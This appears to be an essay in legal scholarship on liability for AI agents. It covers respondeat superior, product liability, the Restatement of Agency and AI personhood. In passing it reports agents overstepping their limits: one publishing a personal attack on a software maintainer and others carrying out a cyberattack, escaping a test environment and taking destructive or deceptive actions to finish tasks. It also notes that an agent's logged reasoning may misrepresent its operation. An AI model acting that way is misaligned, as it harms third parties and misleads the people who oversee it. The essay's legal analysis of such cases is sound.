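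She identifies the principal as the human or humans in control of the system, because victims usually cannot protect themselves against a harmful AI agent, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the agent. Unlike the agent, the principal also responds to the threat of having to pay.

These are good reasons for making a human pay, but the comparison with a judgment-proof employee leaves out the fact that the shop's agent has committed no tort. A penniless driver who runs someone over has committed one, even though suing him is pointless. Lior's argument therefore works better as a case for a new rule of strict liability than as an application of the old one.

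Liability is also hard to assign by control, because the shop could have barred the agent from discussing competitors and the developer could have made the model less prone to inventing facts. Kolt proposes considering how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. This would probably make both liable in the chair example, with shares that depend on what each knew about the model and could change.

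### Refining tort law or reworking it

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely resembles traditional products, so tort law needs only targeted refinements. Many scholars argue that the usual rules about cause and fault do not work for unpredictable software. Herbosch thinks much of this debate exaggerates how different AI is, and calls this "technological exceptionalism."

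One of them concerns causation, since the rival may be unable to prove that better training would have prevented the false answer. Patients face the same difficulty in malpractice cases, because it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have cured them. Courts already have ways of handling this, which Herbosch would extend to AI.

Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, which make an item depart from its intended design, from design defects, which affect the whole product line. A design-defect claim generally involves weighing the product's risks against its usefulness, while a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every precaution. Under that classification, if the model invented the recall because its data confused two furniture makers, the rival would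 not need to prove that the developer was careless.

This would help some victims who would lose under negligence law, but they would still have to find something wrong with the data, the design or someone's conduct. Herbosch also limits the argument to AI that performs specific tasks and lacks general intelligence. Agents that can write code, send messages and publish posts in pursuit of a broad goal already fit that description poorly.

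Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) deals with agents of this broader kind, and one of its cases closely resembles the blog post. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, write blog posts and respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had not reviewed the post.

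Yao reworks three ideas from the law of employment so that a court can apply them to the agent's log, the record of its instructions, messages and actions:

- **Control.** If a person sets only the goal and the agent chooses the means, the person resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability should fall instead on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers.
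- **Authorisation.** A general instruction does not cover steps that are irreversible, affect third parties or have legal consequences. The agent must describe such a step and get confirmation before taking it.
- **Deviation.** A court looks for a chain of steps in the log that connects the harmful act to the assigned goal. If there is none, the agent was on a frolic. The user is then not vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

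Under this approach, the emails about the invented recall are an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The developer or the shop could be liable for letting the agent send them without approval. The accusation against the journalist has no logged connection to answering customers, so the developer would be liable for it. Unlike ordinary respondeat superior, this approach gives the victim of a frolic someone to sue even if nobody was careless. It also replaces the question of what the software meant to do with one a court can investigate.

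Yao's solution relies on product liability law to cover harm to reputation, which that law was not designed to do. It also depends on the log, and Kolt notes that the reasoning an AI agent writes down may not reflect how it actually operates, so its stated goals could mislead a court. Records of what the agent did, such as the emails it sent, are safer evidence. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective.

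### The law in late 2026

California's AB 316, a statute, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The shop in the example could not defeat the rival's claim merely by saying that the agent acted by itself. But as Yao points out, the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers. It also does not make the agent's false answer a tort.

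On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July against Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It opens by alleging that OpenAI itself was at fault because it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects talk of "rogue" AI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging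 Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it.

If California can prove these allegations, it does not need to show that the agents themselves committed a wrong. Under respondeat superior, it would have to show that they did, and that the attack fell within the scope of their work. The complaint gives some support on scope, since it alleges that OpenAI's models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their assigned tasks. Vicarious liability would matter more to a victim if the company had taken proper precautions.

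Members of Congress have proposed changes that focus on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. Such a rule could avoid the missing-wrong objection by attaching liability directly to what a model does. It would also shift the focus away from the operator, whom Chopra and White's theory holds responsible. In the chair example, the rival would have a claim against the company that built the model, even if the shop had put it to work.

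## Whether software can be a legal agent without becoming a legal person

Chopra and White's proposal to make software a legal agent but not a legal person conflicts with the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. This includes human beings, companies and governments but excludes animals and objects. The drafters grouped programs with objects: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

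In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a man has trained his dog to fetch beer from a nearby shop, which charges his account. He still has to pay if the dog goes without being told. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, explain that he has to pay because he is buying the beer himself, by means of the dog, and not because the dog is his agent. A child whose parent lets her shop online can be the parent's agent, but the computer she uses cannot.

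Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances. The drafters also cited only one article in support and did not mention earlier scholars who disagreed. Scholars remain divided. Among those Kolt quotes, Anthony Bellia thinks that a relationship between a person and a bot would be "unrecognizable" as one of principal and agent. Matthew Scherer replies in effect that agency law has always allowed for agents who use their discretion and depart from instructions.

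The Restatement is not legislation, so a court could depart from it. But "at present" qualifies only the sentence about programs, not the requirement of personhood, and a much more capable program would still have no rights or duties. A court that wanted to follow Chopra and White would therefore have to exempt software from that requirement.

### Objections from 2004

Chopra and White answered several such objections in their 2004 paper, including the objection that a program is not a person and so has no legal power to consent. They replied by pointing to the Roman slaves who made contracts for their masters, and called their proposal the "agent as slave" solution. The example shows that a legal system can let a non-person bind a person, but not that American law does so now. It also doesn't show whether software has the necessary abilities, since a Roman slave was a human being who could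 understand a bargain.

Critics also argued that software lacks the intellectual capacity to exchange promises. Chopra and White answered that a shopping website shows all the intelligence its job requires and works more reliably than the telephone clerks it replaces. They would judge its capacity by its conduct, the same standard applied to people under the objective theory of contract.

Another objection was that some legal systems require a contract between principal and agent, which software cannot make. Anglo-American law has no such requirement. Chopra and White thought that countries with this requirement would need either to consider personhood for software or to adopt the Anglo-American rule.

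This reply is incomplete, because Anglo-American law requires the agent's agreement, even if it doesn't require a contract. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, so agency law cannot explain what connects the two. Chopra and White had written only that the principal must be willing. They could extend their objective approach and say that a program agrees by starting work, as a clerk does when she begins to carry out an order. But the clerk's conduct is evidence of agreement because she could have refused, and a program that runs whenever someone starts it gives very little evidence of agreement by running.

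The last objection concerned soundness of mind. A child who cannot make a contract for herself can still make one for an adult if she understands what she is doing. Chopra and White conceded that this doctrine "would need to be adapted" for software without human-like intelligence. That was a larger concession in 2004 than it is now, because a present-day AI agent can explain what an order form commits the buyer to, and a court that judges understanding by conduct would have at least some evidence to consider.

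### Making software a person

If only persons can be agents, the law could make software an agent by making it a person. Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, proposes this for systems that can handle events nobody anticipated. Powell contrasts them with automated programs, which need a structured environment. The beer-fetching dog resembles an automated program, since its errand is familiar and its owner has a running account. Powell thinks the Restatement's drafters had only automated programs in mind.

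Powell prefers to recognise the system itself as a person, arguing that personhood depends on autonomy and that an autonomous system is an end and not merely a means. The supporting evidence is weak. It includes the systems' economic productivity, which tractors share, and the existence of a research field on machine ethics.

The more practical alternative comes from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws as its only member. Some American states may allow the company to continue without members. Where a state does not, the founder can set up two companies that are members of each other. Either way, the company can hold rights and owe duties, so Powell argues that it meets the Restatement's definition and can serve as an agent. Legislatures could easily prevent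 this by amending their company statutes.

### Leaving software a tool

Seng and Tan think none of this is necessary, because the instrumentality view already produces good results. Courts have long enforced contracts made through machines. In 1933, an American court held that a coin-operated gas meter could sell gas "without any working human agency".

Their most useful case for the debate with Chopra and White is *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, in which buyers ordered commercial laser printers at low prices from a Singapore website. The court held that the site's automatic confirmations formed contracts, but the seller escaped them because the prices were a mistake. A court could treat the $9 laptop the same way, without asking what authority the pricing program had. This weakens Chopra's argument that agency law is needed to protect retailers from absurd prices. The defence of mistake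 is less helpful when programs trade with each other and no human sees the price, as happened in Quoine's case.

Seng and Tan also dispute Chopra and White's use of two American cases against the tool view. One concerned a parcel missing from a coin-operated locker, and the other a bag of money left in a bank's night depository. Chopra and White, following the legal scholar Leon Wein, thought the courts had reached inconsistent results because a machine cannot consent. Seng and Tan argue that neither result depended on this. They read the locker case as depending on who had exclusive control of the contents. In the depository case, they say, the bank was responsible for the bag as the customer's property but owed no debt until it had accepted the deposit.

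The disagreement is sharper over online auctions. Suppose a bidder uses eBay's automatic bidding program and means to set a limit of $200. The bidder may type $2,000 by accident, the program may make a purchase the bidder never authorised, or a fault may make it ignore the limit. Chopra and White argue that the tool view makes the bidder primarily liable in all three cases. Under agency law, the bidder would still bear the loss from the typing error, but whoever initially bore the loss from an unauthorised purchase or a fault could recover it from eBay, which has the most control over the program.

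Seng and Tan reply that the bidder, the seller and eBay each act through a separate program. They would make eBay bear the cost of a malfunction, because it developed the programs and has overall control of them, and leave other losses with the party whose program made the error. This is a sensible result for malfunctions, but it does not follow from the tool view alone. If a program is only its user's instrument, the bidder is responsible for a faulty $2,000 bid. Seng and Tan assign the cost to eBay by asking who built and controls the software, much as Chopra and White do.

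For injuries, Seng and Tan would ask whether the user took reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the program. They say a claimant has to prove fault on either approach. But respondeat superior requires no fault by the employer, as in the furniture shop example.

Seng and Tan also deny that any existing software is truly autonomous, because humans set the goals it pursues. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant, but it was still pursuing the goal its designers had given it. Seng and Tan classify all such programs as weak AI, which cannot take on an arbitrary range of new tasks. That description fits newer agents built on language models less well, because Desai and Riedl describe these as open-ended, with no apparent limit to the actions they can generate.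 But Seng and Tan's legal conclusion does not depend on whether software is weak AI, since they hold that even conscious software could not be a legal agent until the law made it a person.

### Agency law as a guide for engineers

Kolt avoids the dispute about status by using agency law only as an "analytic lens". If a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, agency law raises questions such as which methods the user has authorised and what the agent must disclose. An agent can typically appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The same issue arises when an AI agent creates other agents to do part of its work.

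Kolt is less hopeful about agency law's methods of control. Commissions and lawsuits influence human agents because people care about money. Software may not, and Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that programming it to care would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. AI agents also often fail through incompetence, which financial incentives won't correct, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

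Desai and Riedl agree that software does not fear penalties. They would give engineers agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. In one of their examples, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the postal service would have charged $75. She probably had implied authority, because the employer stressed the urgency and said nothing about cost. Developers have a similar problem with instructions that leave most choices open. Agency law addresses this problem partly through the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl find that duty missing from computer science's theory of agents and want developers to include it when they train AI agents.

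They would also rely on the interfaces through which programs deal with each other. An AI agent cannot buy blueberries from a shop whose system refuses its order. An interface can also require the agent to disclose whom it represents and how far its authority extends. A supplier who receives a $50,000 offer from a purchasing program with a $5,000 limit could then see the limit before agreeing.

These are good ways to prevent disputes, but courts would still need a rule for the disputes that remain. The point about penalties does little to weaken Chopra and White's three rules, because an agent's authorised contract binds the principal whether or not the agent fears a lawsuit. Under their theory, the operator, who does care about money, pays.

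### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would impose legal duties on AI agents directly. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and gives it duties, even if it has no rights. They see no logical obstacle to having duties without rights, just as people in comas have rights but few duties. Their criterion is whether an entity can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

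They are mainly concerned with settings such as government, where officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits. An AI agent there might carry out an illegal order that a human employee would refuse. They want the law to require that such agents be able to recognise and refuse illegal orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues regard giving AI agents legal duties as a complement to holding principals liable through respondeat superior. It could also repair the weakest part of Chopra and White's theory, because an AI agent that owed duties to other people could breach them, and its operator could then be held liable for that wrong. The AI would still not qualify as an agent under the Restatement, which requires rights as well as duties.

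O'Keefe and colleagues identify enslaved people as the historical exception, humans who had legal duties but no rights, and they reject slavery as a model. They also doubt that a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became economically and socially important. The same doubt applies to Chopra and White's theory, since it starts from the Roman slave.

### The book's chapter on personhood

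In the book's introduction, which Chopra quoted during the 2012 symposium, Chopra and White distinguish dependent from independent legal persons. They conclude that artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for either status in the right circumstances. In their 2004 paper, they similarly point out that corporations, children and mentally incapacitated people are legal persons but may need others to act for them.

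Chopra and White attribute objections to legal personhood for software to "human chauvinism" and to confusing being human with being a legal person. Legal systems have recognised temples and idols as persons. Chopra and White expect them to recognise software too, once it occupies a sufficiently "rich and complex" place in social and economic life.

The 2004 paper suggests that the case for making software a legal person might be stronger if the software can receive, hold and pay money and remain solvent, since there is little point in imposing debts on something that cannot pay. It might also help if the software changes its behaviour when threatened with punishment. But Chopra and White treat no ability as indispensable, because the law has treated infants, who have little moral sense, and even ships, which have no intelligence, as persons. They therefore expect a legislature to settle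 the matter, perhaps by providing for software to be registered as companies are.

Registering artificial agents requires knowing what counts as one agent. Chopra and White noted that many copies of a program communicating with each other might be one entity or a group. The problem has grown now that AI agents can create other agents during a task.

The law has treated temples and ships as persons, which shows that it can make a person of almost anything but gives little help in deciding when it should. Seng and Tan suggest a more practical test. Corporations have publicly disclosed share capital, which helps anyone dealing with them decide whether to ask for security. Software would need something comparable before a claim against it was worth having.

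### The symposium of February 2012

Most of the early contributors to the *Concurring Opinions* symposium wrote about personhood. During the symposium, Chopra complained that they had chosen the "sexier" argument and had not yet addressed the chapters on contracts and knowledge. His own post shows why personhood drew readers, since he added that software might already qualify as a legal person for contracting, given how courts have approached personhood.

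In *Complex Systems and Law* (2012), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann treats software as one of many systems whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of their parts. He begins with a case that the electricity company Consolidated Edison lost after blaming a computer for a negligent decision to cut off a customer's power. He compares this defence to saying that Bob the lineman, not the company, had cut off the power.

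Grimmelmann's other examples include nations, mobs, Wikipedia and the market that turned against residential mortgages. His last example is people. Nobody fully understands the brain that produces a person's thoughts, but the law still holds the person accountable rather than the amygdala. Grimmelmann reads Chopra and White as asking when the law may disregard the inner workings of software, as it already does with people.

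The comparison helps explain why the law might treat a complicated system as a single actor, but complexity alone is not enough. A corporation, unlike a mob or a market, can be a defendant because it has rules about who speaks for it and property from which to pay. An AI agent usually has neither, which is a good reason to hold its operator responsible instead.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a human-like agent could lead to legal personhood for software, which companies could then use to shield themselves from liability. They point to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to give it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". It also suggested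 that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the defence.

Chopra and White's theory would not have helped Air Canada. By putting the chatbot on its website, the airline gave customers reason to believe that the chatbot could describe its discounts, so what the chatbot told them about discounts would count as coming from the airline. A company is ordinarily responsible for its agents because they are its agents, so Air Canada was wrong to use agency as a defense.

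Personhood alone would not have been a defence. A human call-centre employee is a legal person responsible for her own actions, but the airline is still liable for what she tells customers in the course of her job.

Desai and Riedl have better grounds for thinking that legal agency may lead to personhood. In 2004, Chopra and White suggested that the law might move from treating software like a slave to treating it as a person. A business could then try to exploit the change by placing its chatbot in a memberless company of the kind Powell describes, calling that company an independent contractor, and leaving customers to sue an entity with no money. But the business would have to deny that the chatbot was its agent, which is the opposite of what Chopra and White propose.

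Chopra and White's theory lets operators disown some of what their software does, even if the software is not a legal person. If a company's purchasing program overstated the company's budget to a supplier, agency law would let the company disclaim the resulting contract, while the tool view would not. The supplier might then have only an uncertain claim against whoever designed the program.
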